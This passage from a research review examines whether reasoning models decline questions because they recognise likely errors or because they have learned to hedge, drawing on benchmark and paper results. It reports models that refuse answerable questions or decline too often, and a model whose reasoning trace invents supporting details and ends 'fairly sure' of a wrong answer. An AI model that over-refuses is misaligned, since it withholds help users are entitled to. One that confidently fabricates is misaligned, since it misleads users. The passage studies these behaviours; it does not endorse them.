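Google's Gemini models have much more knowledge and show the same pattern. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number of questions declined or only partly answered rose from 240 to 1,346. Right answers fell by 39 and wrong answers by 1,067. If the newer model had kept the older one's knowledge and withheld answers at random, it would have lost about 640 right answers. As with the OpenAI pair, this is strong evidence that the model declines more often when its answer would be wrong. It does not show whether the model's internal signal of correctness improved or Google's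 training made the model act on a signal it already had.

OpenAI's flagship models also became more cautious in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort. Accuracy rose by 4 points. Declining more questions can lower accuracy but not raise it, so Astra must also have recalled or worked out more facts than Sol.

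By contrast, Anthropic's newest model in the table, Claude Fable 5.1, declined less often. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Claude Opus 5, and left fewer unanswered or partly answered than Claude Fable 5. It gave about 1.8 percentage points more right answers than Fable 5 and 1.8 points more wrong ones. The extra answers were therefore right about half the time, and at that rate answering scores the same as declining. A slightly lower confidence threshold for answering would produce this result with no change in self-knowledge, although new knowledge may also have contributed.

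Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the same change for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, and the difference in net score was within the margin of error. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's results on Anthropic's internal set of hard questions written by people. The model was right on 60.1%, wrong on 27% and unsure on 12.9%, so it declined fairly rarely despite the difficulty. A newer reasoning model may well decline less than the one it replaces, as developers have not moved steadily toward more abstention.

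### The same model with more and less thinking

Artificial Analysis tested several models at more than one thinking level, so comparing each model with itself across levels removes most of the difference in training. These figures are from its March 2026 results.

| Model and thinking level | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, off | 22% | 32% | 46% | 41% |
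| Claude 4 Sonnet, on | 22% | 22% | 56% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, off | 45% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 46% | 33% | 21% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 18% | 72% | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 22% | 33% | 45% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 24% | 41% | 35% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2, off | 29% | 43% | 28% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 38% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 44% | 45% | 11% | 49% |
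| GLM-4.6, off | 21% | 52% | 27% | 28% |
| GLM-4.6, on | 27% | 69% | 4% | 28% |

Claude 4 Sonnet comes closest to what the self-knowledge explanation predicts. With thinking on, it withheld 577 more answers, giving 571 fewer wrong answers and only 6 fewer right ones. Had it withheld the same number at random, it would have lost about 240 right answers. The 6 is a net figure, and thinking may have helped the model recall some facts while it declined other questions it would have got right.

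By contrast, GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, declined far less with thinking on, and its selective accuracy stayed at 28%. The additional answers were right about as often as the ones it already gave with thinking off. If thinking did not change which facts the model could recall, its refusals with thinking off had almost no relation to correctness. Pure hedging would predict this, though here the version without thinking was the one that hedged.

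GPT-5 mini declined far more questions at medium effort than at minimal effort, and made fewer than half as many errors. At high effort it answered more questions than at medium, but most of the extra answers were wrong. GPT-5.2 also answered more often at its highest setting, where it gave 6 points more right answers and 7 points more wrong ones than at medium. More thinking seems to give these models more candidate answers, and they offer many that are no more likely to be right than wrong.

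More recent results differ less between neighbouring effort levels. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a net score of 35 at its second-highest effort setting and 37 at its highest, and the model's accuracy rose from 60% to 61%. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up.

Turning thinking on made some models decline more and others less, so reasoning does not always increase abstention. Even where abstention rose and became more selective, as in Claude 4 Sonnet, the comparison does not show that thinking improved the model's self-knowledge. Developers may train models to respond differently after a reasoning trace than when they answer immediately. A model could then apply a stricter threshold for answering whenever thinking is on, even if its confidence is just as informative with thinking off.

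### Limits of a single result for each model

Each row in these tables is one point on a risk-coverage curve, which is not enough to tell a stricter threshold from a better signal. Two leading models illustrate the difficulty. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' test that drops questions most models could already answer, gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declined or partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly, and its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% incorrectly.

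Carbon is the better choice for a user who wants few errors, and it appears to have better self-knowledge. But Fable 5.1 might be able to match it by declining more. To do so, it would have to withhold 17 of its 22 wrong answers while losing only 9 of its 68 right ones. It would need to be good at recognizing which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and the published results don't establish whether it is, because nobody has graded it at a stricter threshold.

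Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4%. But it is not among the top three by net score, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly, and it must have declined or only partly answered about half.

Results also depend on how the tester runs the model. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share the same weights, but Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 (57 on Artificial Analysis's scale), while Artificial Analysis measured 43 for Fable 5.1 on the original test. Anthropic used only the public questions, but this probably explains little of the gap, because Artificial Analysis found an average difference of 0.2 points between public and private questions across 86 models on the revised test.

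Anthropic's safety filters can send a flagged question to an older Claude model. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions, when it tested Fable 5 on its full set of benchmarks. Some of the refusals and errors attributed to Fable 5 may therefore have come from the older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Instructions can also affect how often a model declines. In experiments by Servajean and Servajean, a warning about risk was enough to shift GPT-5's criterion for answering. A company's chat product may use a different system prompt from the one in a benchmark run, so the model may decline a different share of its users' questions.

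Outsiders also cannot check what training contributed. In its account of how it trained Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it used public web data, other datasets and synthetic data, then fine-tuned the model toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. The account does not cover whether this process rewarded or penalized "I don't know", or whether any of it changed after Mythos 5. The system card shows that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5, but not whether Anthropic intended the change.

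## Experiments that vary the amount of thinking

Outsiders cannot see how training affected a released model's refusals, but if the model is open, they can keep its weights fixed and vary how long it reasons. They can also compare a reasoning model with a chat model from the same family. Only the self-knowledge explanation predicts that a model's confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones better when it reasons longer.

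### Forced budgets and an outside threshold

Jurayj and colleagues gave two open reasoning models, DeepSeek R1-32B and s1-32B, the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They used 76 token budgets, from 500 to 8,000 in steps of 100. To enforce each budget, they used Muennighoff and colleagues' method, which appends "Wait" if a model tries to stop early and cuts the model off at the limit.

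They then calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Every AIME answer is a number from 000 to 999, so all answers have the same number of tokens and none gets a lower score for being longer. A rule outside the model released an answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

The models did not abstain themselves, so a learned preference for saying "I don't know" could not have raised the abstention rate. Cautious phrases in the trace might have shifted that probability a little, but the experiment mainly tests the signal rather than the model's tendency to hedge.

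With a confidence threshold of 0, accuracy rose steadily with the thinking budget. At 0.95, the rule released few or no answers at small budgets, and those it released were mostly right. Abstentions became less frequent as the budget grew, and selective accuracy sometimes fell. R1-32B's average confidence in its right answers also rose with the budget, even though these came to include problems it had missed at smaller budgets.

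Jurayj and colleagues conclude that extra thinking can help models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. This conclusion requires evidence that confidence rises faster for right answers than for wrong ones. The researchers plot both kinds of answer across thinking budgets but do not report an AUROC.

Their scoring experiment provides better evidence. They set the penalty for a wrong answer at 0, 1 or 20 points. With no penalty and no abstention, the two models improved at similar rates as the budget grew. With a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.95, both scored much better than when they answered everything, and R1-32B pulled well ahead of s1-32B at larger budgets. Since their overall accuracy was similar, R1-32B's confidence was probably the better guide to which answers to release. (If the confidence values were accurate as probabilities, the best threshold for this penalty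 would be 0.5. The researchers do not suggest that 0.95 is the best choice.)

With only thirty problems, each one is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a model with a true accuracy of 50% would often score 9 points higher or lower by chance. When the rule releases only ten answers, a single error changes selective accuracy by 10 points. Using 76 budgets does not solve this, because the problems are the same each time.

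### Abstaining because the reasoning is unfinished

Selective accuracy can fall even if the model's thinking does not get worse. Suppose that at a small thinking budget, five easy answers pass a strict confidence threshold, and all five are right. At a larger budget, the same five pass along with ten harder ones, seven of which are right. Selective accuracy drops from 100% to 80%, but the user gets seven more right answers and keeps the original five.

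*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) measures a similar effect in two small reasoning models on mathematics problems. Accuracy among unfinished traces fell after about 2,000 tokens because traces that finish early are usually right, so the ones that remained were a harder set. The fall looks like harm from overthinking, but the traces that kept going became more accurate between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, by 8.5 points in the smaller model and 20 points in the larger.

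A tight budget can also produce abstentions that have nothing to do with self-knowledge. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares strict token limits with advisory ones that a model may overrun. In the longer-reasoning condition, relaxing a limit of about 4,000 tokens cut abstention from 81% to 32% and raised accuracy by 43 points. The whole gain came from questions that the system had abstained on under the strict limit and now answered correctly. Most abstentions at the strict limit therefore happened because the model had not reached an answer yet. Some of the low confidence at small budgets in Jurayj and colleagues' experiment probably has the same cause.

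Asking a model to think for a certain length controls its thinking much less well than enforcing a budget. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Accuracy was flat across the requested budgets. A study that varies only the requested length may find no effect of thinking because the amount of thinking hardly changed.

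### Reasoning models and their chat counterparts

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two test factual recall, and the other four are multiple-choice sets in mathematics and other subjects. Each model had to answer each question, assess its confidence and then choose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

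They report that the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The exact count is slightly uncertain because the main tables print identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, and one set may be a copying error. The count also seems to omit a small exception in the appendix, where R1-Distill had a higher ECE than its chat counterpart on one mathematics set (0.105 against 0.094).

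The recall questions give the fairest comparison because thinking adds little accuracy on them. These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for three pairs without the duplicated figures.

| Chat model → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81% → 82% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
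| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 72% → 69% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |

GLM's AUROC rose by 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, so an easier task cannot explain the gain. The other two gains, about 0.014 each, could be chance, because AUROC varied with a standard deviation of about 0.02 when Yoon and colleagues resampled the questions for the Qwen pair. ECE improved more consistently than AUROC.

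The wording of the request also matters. When the researchers asked the chat models for four candidate answers with a confidence for each, GLM-4's AUROC rose to 0.737 and EXAONE 3.5's to 0.771, slightly above EXAONE Deep's. When they asked all the models for a plain probability instead of one of ten levels, the reasoning models' lead grew in two of the three pairs, and EXAONE's AUROC went from 0.688 to 0.841. The reasoning models usually did better, but the size of their lead varied.

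The chat models also reasoned step by step in these tests, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning by models with different training. To study thinking within one model, Yoon and colleagues cut each reasoning trace at eleven points, from start to end, and made the model answer at each one. The reasoning models' confidence generally improved steadily along the trace, while the chat models' confidence did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse.

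R1-Distill's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.689 with no reasoning trace to 0.782 with the full trace, while its accuracy rose only from 70% to 73%. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be unambiguous, AUROC rose from 0.618 to 0.749 and accuracy from 46% to 49%. The weights were the same throughout, so the trace must have helped the model rank its answers. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, since a model trained to reason first might be unusually bad at judging answers it has to give immediately.

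### Removing doubt or exploration from the trace

If the trace helps, the useful part could be its content or its cautious tone. To test this, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill's traces, mostly using GPT-4.1, and asked R1-Distill for an answer and a confidence level based on the edited text. One version removed or rephrased expressions such as "I think" and "maybe" but kept the steps of the argument. Another kept only the steps that supported the final answer and removed alternatives, corrections and backtracking.

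In one example, the question is which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. In the original trace, the model suggests Denmark, considers whether the order might belong to Sweden or Norway, and ends "fairly confident" but not certain. The version without doubt phrases still discusses Sweden and Norway but states that Denmark has the order. The version without exploration contains only a short case for Denmark.

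| Trace given to R1-Distill | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without doubt phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without exploration and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

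Removing the doubt phrases made the model overconfident, and ECE more than doubled on TriviaQA. But AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.837, so the model's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The phrases had lowered its confidence without helping it rank its answers. A model that abstained below a fixed confidence level would abstain more often with the phrases in its trace, which would fit the learned-hedging explanation.

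Learned phrases of doubt can still be useful. They brought this model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, which matters to anyone who reads "70%" as a probability. (Whether doubt in an unedited trace predicts an error is a separate question, because this experiment removed the phrases from right and wrong answers alike.)

Removing exploration and backtracking from the reasoning trace lowered AUROC to 0.734 on TriviaQA and raised ECE to 0.161. This fits the self-knowledge explanation, in which trying alternatives gives a model information about its answer. The edited trace contains only the reasoning that supports the final answer, so a wrong answer can look as well supported as a right one.

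The size of the drop depends on the comparison. GPT-4.1 received only the part of the trace before the passage assessing confidence, so the version without that passage is probably the closer baseline. Against this baseline, removing exploration lowered AUROC by 0.029 on TriviaQA and raised it by 0.010 on NonambigQA. Removing doubt phrases raised AUROC by 0.074 on TriviaQA and 0.066 on NonambigQA. Removing exploration made calibration much worse on both datasets, but the evidence that exploration improves discrimination is much weaker.

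Yoon and colleagues warn that the gain from removing doubt phrases partly reflects how the model used the confidence levels. Without those phrases, the model chose 95% or 65% almost every time on TriviaQA, and they think using only two levels gave it a higher AUROC than the original's wider spread. They explain the three exceptions in their main comparison similarly. On multiple-choice questions, chat models tended to state 95% if their own answer was among the options and 85% if they had to pick the closest one.

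Merging confidence levels can raise AUROC only when the finer distinctions were partly noise, because it cannot help if each higher level is more accurate than the one below it. With two levels, an AUROC of 0.837 means that the share of right answers given 95% confidence was about 67 percentage points higher than the share of wrong answers given 95%. This signal is coarse but useful, because a user could avoid many errors by abstaining on the answers given 65%. The caveat is still a good reason not to read the rise in AUROC as finer self-knowledge.

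The editing may also have added information. GPT-4.1 probably knows the answers to many trivia questions and might have rephrased right and wrong claims slightly differently. Accuracy stayed at 73%, so it did not simply correct the answers. The researchers checked 100 of the traces without doubt phrases, and 91 met their requirements, which included staying true to the original. That check might have missed small differences in tone.

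The chat models also gained from long reasoning, with no change in their weights. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning on other trivia questions into the prompt. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its accuracy from 78% to 80%. Qwen2.5's AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784, with accuracy unchanged at 71%. These baselines used a two-step prompt, with which the chat models did poorly. Compared with their AUROC under the ordinary prompt, GLM-4 still gained 0.12, but Qwen2.5 gained only 0.015. At least for GLM-4, then, better discrimination did not require training on reasoning. Learning only a cautious tone from the examples would not clearly explain the rise in AUROC.

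When the researchers appended "Wait" to finished traces to force more reasoning, confidence did not reliably improve. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the amount.

### More thinking and more overconfidence

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, report that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but this does not hold everywhere. Their experiment on depth used two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, at low, medium and high effort. Deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average across the datasets.

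On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, ECE is roughly their average confidence minus their accuracy, so confidence must have risen by about 5 points, less than accuracy did. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose considerably more. On StrategyQA, which the models found easier, little changed.

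The same reading explains why calibration followed accuracy in Mei and colleagues' main comparison of four reasoning models. Across the five datasets, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its ECE ranged from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for a Gemini model. A model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would produce a perfect negative correlation as long as its accuracy stayed below 90% on every dataset. Their results show that confidence rose on hard factual questions, but they don't report AUROC, so we can't tell whether the models became worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

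They also tested whether reviewing the trace helps, a procedure they call introspective uncertainty quantification. A model in a new session received the first session's reasoning and answer, and gave a new confidence without changing the answer. In one example, the model answered with 75% confidence that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra in 1961 (the correct year was 1969). In the second session, it wrote that the reasoning relied on rough guesses from Serra's biography and lowered its confidence to 20%.

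The instructions for the second session had a large effect. A neutral request to reason about uncertainty slightly increased average ECE, while a request to look for flaws reduced it, with the largest reduction on SimpleQA. Calibration improved most clearly for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude. The strictest version, which also hid the first confidence level, slightly increased ECE on StrategyQA.

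That pattern is hard to attribute to self-knowledge alone. Telling a model to find flaws could lower its confidence in everything, which reduces ECE where the model is overconfident and can increase it where the model is usually right. Zeng and colleagues asked models to reflect on a problem and its solution without asking for flaws. On SimpleQA, this lowered ECE for all three chat models but raised it for all five reasoning models, including from 0.324 to 0.551 for DeepSeek R1. A harsher prompt may therefore explain much of the effect that Mei and colleagues credit to introspection.

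### Fewer refusals after reasoning training

Zeng and colleagues compared chat models with related reasoning models and found that the reasoning models refused far less often. The counts below combine SimpleQA and FreshQA, two sets of factual questions.

| Size or family | Chat model | After fine-tuning on traces | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
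| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 480 | – | 81 |

The prompt asked for a best guess and did not mention declining, so the chat models were refusing despite the instruction. They tended to refuse questions that the reasoning models were less likely to get right. The 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on traces was right on 17.5% of the questions that it and the chat model of the same size both answered, almost the same as the chat model, but on only 3.7% of those that it alone attempted. DeepSeek R1 was right on 34.6% of the questions that it and V3 both answered and 11.4% of those V3 had declined.

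On the SimpleQA questions each model attempted, AUROC barely changed at 32 billion parameters, from 0.615 in the chat model to 0.611 after fine-tuning and 0.615 after reinforcement learning. The chat model had declined many questions it would likely have gotten wrong, which probably made its AUROC lower than it would have been on the full set. Reasoning training removed most of the refusals without improving AUROC, so it seems to have lowered the threshold for answering, which is the opposite of learned hedging.

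Most of the reasoning models in this comparison began from a base model that had never received the chat model's training, so they may never have learned to refuse. To check this, the researchers tested two reasoning models that began as chat models. The 32-billion-parameter model declined 43 questions. The 70-billion-parameter model declined 78, while its chat counterpart declined 1,107. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces therefore appears to undo refusal behavior that a model has already learned. But reasoning training does not inevitably reduce refusals. Zeng and colleagues contrast these results with those of OpenAI's o1, which in earlier tests declined more often than the chat model GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

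### A larger test of thinking budgets

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) ran the broadest experiment on thinking budgets, covering 14 reasoning models, in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They varied effort settings or token budgets, or appended "Wait", depending on what each model allowed. The models answered three sets of factual questions without access to search. Most of the models were told to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

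More thinking did not consistently improve accuracy for most models, and several gave many more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, as the reasoning became at least eight times longer, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini. Artificial Analysis had also recorded more errors from GPT-5 mini at high effort than at medium.

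Zhao and colleagues then looked at individual questions whose outcome had changed. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at lower effort. In one trace, the model first suggested that a computer scientist had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details and ended "fairly sure" of a wrong date. Here additional thinking seems to have raised the model's confidence in a wrong answer. If that happens often, its confidence becomes a less reliable indication of whether it is right.

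They see signs of confirmation bias in where the wrong answers first appear. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b's eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace on average, compared with 17% at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens. The model wrote much more after finding its answer at high effort, but this doesn't show that it settled on one too soon.

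By contrast, more thinking reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA for two models, by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by 12 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. On about nine in ten of the questions they no longer got wrong, the models declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

This is the pattern in dispute, a reasoning model that abstains more after thinking longer, but we can't tell from these results whether the cause is better self-knowledge or learned hedging. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered only about 6% of SimpleQA questions correctly. At that accuracy, declining at random would remove about 16 wrong answers for every right one. The model could therefore avoid 12 wrong answers per hundred questions and lose less than one right answer, too small a loss to notice, even if it couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong.

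In some cases, one sentence in the prompt changed a model's threshold for answering far more than thousands of extra reasoning tokens did. When Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only when sure, both declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two models.

They also give a theoretical reason why thinking should not help with isolated facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, that do not follow from any general pattern. A model that thinks longer is only processing its prompt and its fixed weights, so its output cannot contain more information about the true answer than those do, and it cannot recall a date it never stored.

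The argument limits how accurate a model's answers and confidence can become. But a quick answer may not use all the stored information. A model might retrieve a weakly stored competing answer only after several sentences of reasoning. Reasoning could then improve both recall and self-knowledge up to that limit. In mathematics, the answer follows from the question itself, so further computation can help much more.

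### Whether task, size or metric explains the conflict

The task explains a good deal. Zeng and colleagues' AUROC figures for the same two pairs of models differ greatly between kinds of question.

| Task | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-32B | DeepSeek V3 → R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.695 → 0.813 | 0.798 → 0.942 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.556 → 0.777 | 0.696 → 0.908 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.603 → 0.798 | 0.719 → 0.793 |
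| SuperGPQA (many academic subjects) | 0.644 → 0.659 | 0.645 → 0.657 |
| FreshQA (factual questions) | 0.732 → 0.769 | 0.740 → 0.767 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.615 → 0.611 | 0.695 → 0.705 |

AUROC rose most for both pairs on logic puzzles, where a model can check its work, and also rose clearly on competition mathematics and GPQA. Accuracy rose sharply on all three, which can raise AUROC without better self-assessment. On FreshQA, the accuracy of both pairs changed by only about one point, so accuracy is less likely to explain the AUROC gains of about 0.03. These gains are similar to the smaller ones Yoon and colleagues found on recall questions. SuperGPQA shows that a hard academic test does not guarantee a large gain.

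Access to information may matter more than whether a task is labelled a reasoning task. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash had to guess how confident climate scientists were in statements from official reports. Raising its thinking budget from 0 to 384 tokens increased its overestimate of their confidence from 6% to 21%. Without web search, its accuracy peaked at 45% with a small thinking budget, but it reached 88% when the model could search. The model was judging the scientists' confidence rather than its own answers, so this is only indirect evidence about self-knowledge.

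Two studies of numerical estimates also found different effects of higher reasoning effort. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time but did so only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher effort widened the ranges, but they did not contain the true figure significantly more often, which resembles hedging. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), where models made forecasts with background information, higher effort generally made the ranges narrower and more reliable, although GPT-5.1 gained little.

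Model size explains less. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with size. The smaller reasoning models that Zeng and colleagues tested were worse calibrated than chat models on SimpleQA, while DeepSeek R1 was much better calibrated than V3. But R1 refused far less often than V3, its AUROC on SimpleQA was only 0.01 higher, and GPT-5 gave more wrong answers with more thinking. Larger models seem to state confidence that better matches their accuracy, without being much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on these questions.

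Model size can't fully explain the conflict, because Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-32B against R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.042 on TriviaQA in the first study and rose from 0.623 to 0.702 on SimpleQA in the second, so the same pair of models seems to support opposite conclusions. AUROC, however, changed by only +0.013 and −0.004. Much of the conflict is therefore about whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy on each test. In both studies, reasoning training made little difference to how well the models' confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones on recall questions.

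The type of confidence also matters. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, against 0.48 for the other models. Those models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides reasoning. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for caution about any experiment in which a model solves a problem and rates its confidence in the same reply. In such replies, the internal pattern behind stated confidence conflicted with the pattern associated with being right, but the two partly agreed when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem.

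A model's stated confidence may also reflect its decision to answer more than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), reasoning models could commit to an answer or abstain. In 15 of 16 tests, their stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Log-probability confidence, available in seven of the tests, showed no such bias. Jurayj and colleagues used log-probability confidence, while the separate papers by Yoon, Mei and Zeng and their colleagues all used stated confidence.

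Yoon and colleagues found the clearest gains in discrimination at similar accuracy, but they did not measure how often the models would abstain. Zhao and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues did count refusals, and most models refused less after more thinking or after reasoning training. A better signal during reasoning therefore does not by itself lead a model to decline more often. For models that do decline more often, such as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, studies still need to measure the accuracy of the withheld answers at each thinking budget, on questions the model can often get right.

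## Tests with questions that have no answer

To judge whether a model was right to decline a factual question, researchers must find out what it would have answered. If a question has no answer, declining is right whatever the model knows. Researchers can also pair a flawed question with a sound version to see whether a model declines only the flawed one. Reasoning models should do well on these pairs if reasoning improves the decision to abstain, and they should at least decline often if training has made them cautious. The first large test found that reasoning models declined less often than the models they came from.

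### A benchmark of unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, so a reliable model should ask for it before naming an amount.

The benchmark covers six scenarios. A question may lack a necessary fact, as with the dog, or leave the user's intention unclear. It may rest on a false premise, such as asking when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. Other questions concern matters of opinion, things nobody knows yet (the host of the 2050 Olympics) and facts that may have changed since the model's training. For mathematics and science, the researchers removed the background from well-known test problems, leaving only the final question, and kept the originals for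 comparison.

The study tested 20 models, the newest from late 2024 and early 2025, and measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. The judge counted a reply with enough caveats as an abstention, so a model could pass when asked for a dose by naming one and adding a clear warning. The judge's instructions included the correct label for each question, which may have influenced its verdict in doubtful cases.

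Model size made almost no difference. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, and the 405-billion-parameter version abstained on 68%. On most datasets, the models rarely abstained on questions that had an answer.

### Reasoning training and longer thinking

The test included two reasoning models along with the chat models they were built from. Qwen2.5 32B abstained on 71% of unanswerable questions, and its reasoning version, s1.1, on 43%. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66%, and its reasoning version, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, on 46%. These drops of 28 and 20 percentage points average 24, so the average drop of 24% that Kirichenko and colleagues report is in percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 75% to 80% in the Qwen pair and from 78% to 81% in the Llama pair. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects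 in which reasoning models receive the most training.

The test may exaggerate the drop. The judge saw only the final reply, and the researchers inserted "Final Answer:" before s1.1's reply, which could push the model toward a short, definite answer. The chat models had more room for caveats.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) later tested six families of open models, each with a chat version and a reasoning version. The models could reply freely and were warned that information might be missing. Overall, the chat versions handled unanswerable questions better than answerable ones, and the reasoning versions did the opposite. Better answers to the answerable questions may explain part of this contrast. All the reasoning models were also worse at abstaining than the 83 people who judged a small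 sample of the same questions.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied s1.1's thinking budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with the budget. Abstention did not improve on one set of school mathematics problems and fell on another. As in other budget experiments, some abstentions at small budgets may only mean that the model hadn't finished reasoning, but on unanswerable questions they are still scored as correct.

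R1-Distill showed a similar trend on the harder problems. On school mathematics it often stopped before 512 tokens, so the limit had little effect. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 63% of graduate-level science questions at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, while its results on two sets of mathematics problems hardly changed.

To find out which part of training affects abstention, the researchers tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version after each training stage. The developers first fine-tuned the models on example answers, then trained them on preference data that ranks one answer to a prompt above another, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

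| Stage | 8B: accuracy | 8B: abstention | 70B: accuracy | 70B: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After example answers | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After preference training | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Abstention fell by only one or two points in the last training stage. The researchers suggest that a reward for clear-cut correct answers discourages models from expressing uncertainty. R1-Distill and s1.1, which learned to reason by imitating traces from other models, without reinforcement learning of their own, lost 20 and 28 points. Imitating worked solutions that nearly always end in an answer may therefore reduce abstention more than the reward does. For questions with missing context, Tülu's abstention dropped most sharply in the first stage, and the researchers suspect that the training examples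 contained few such questions.

### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

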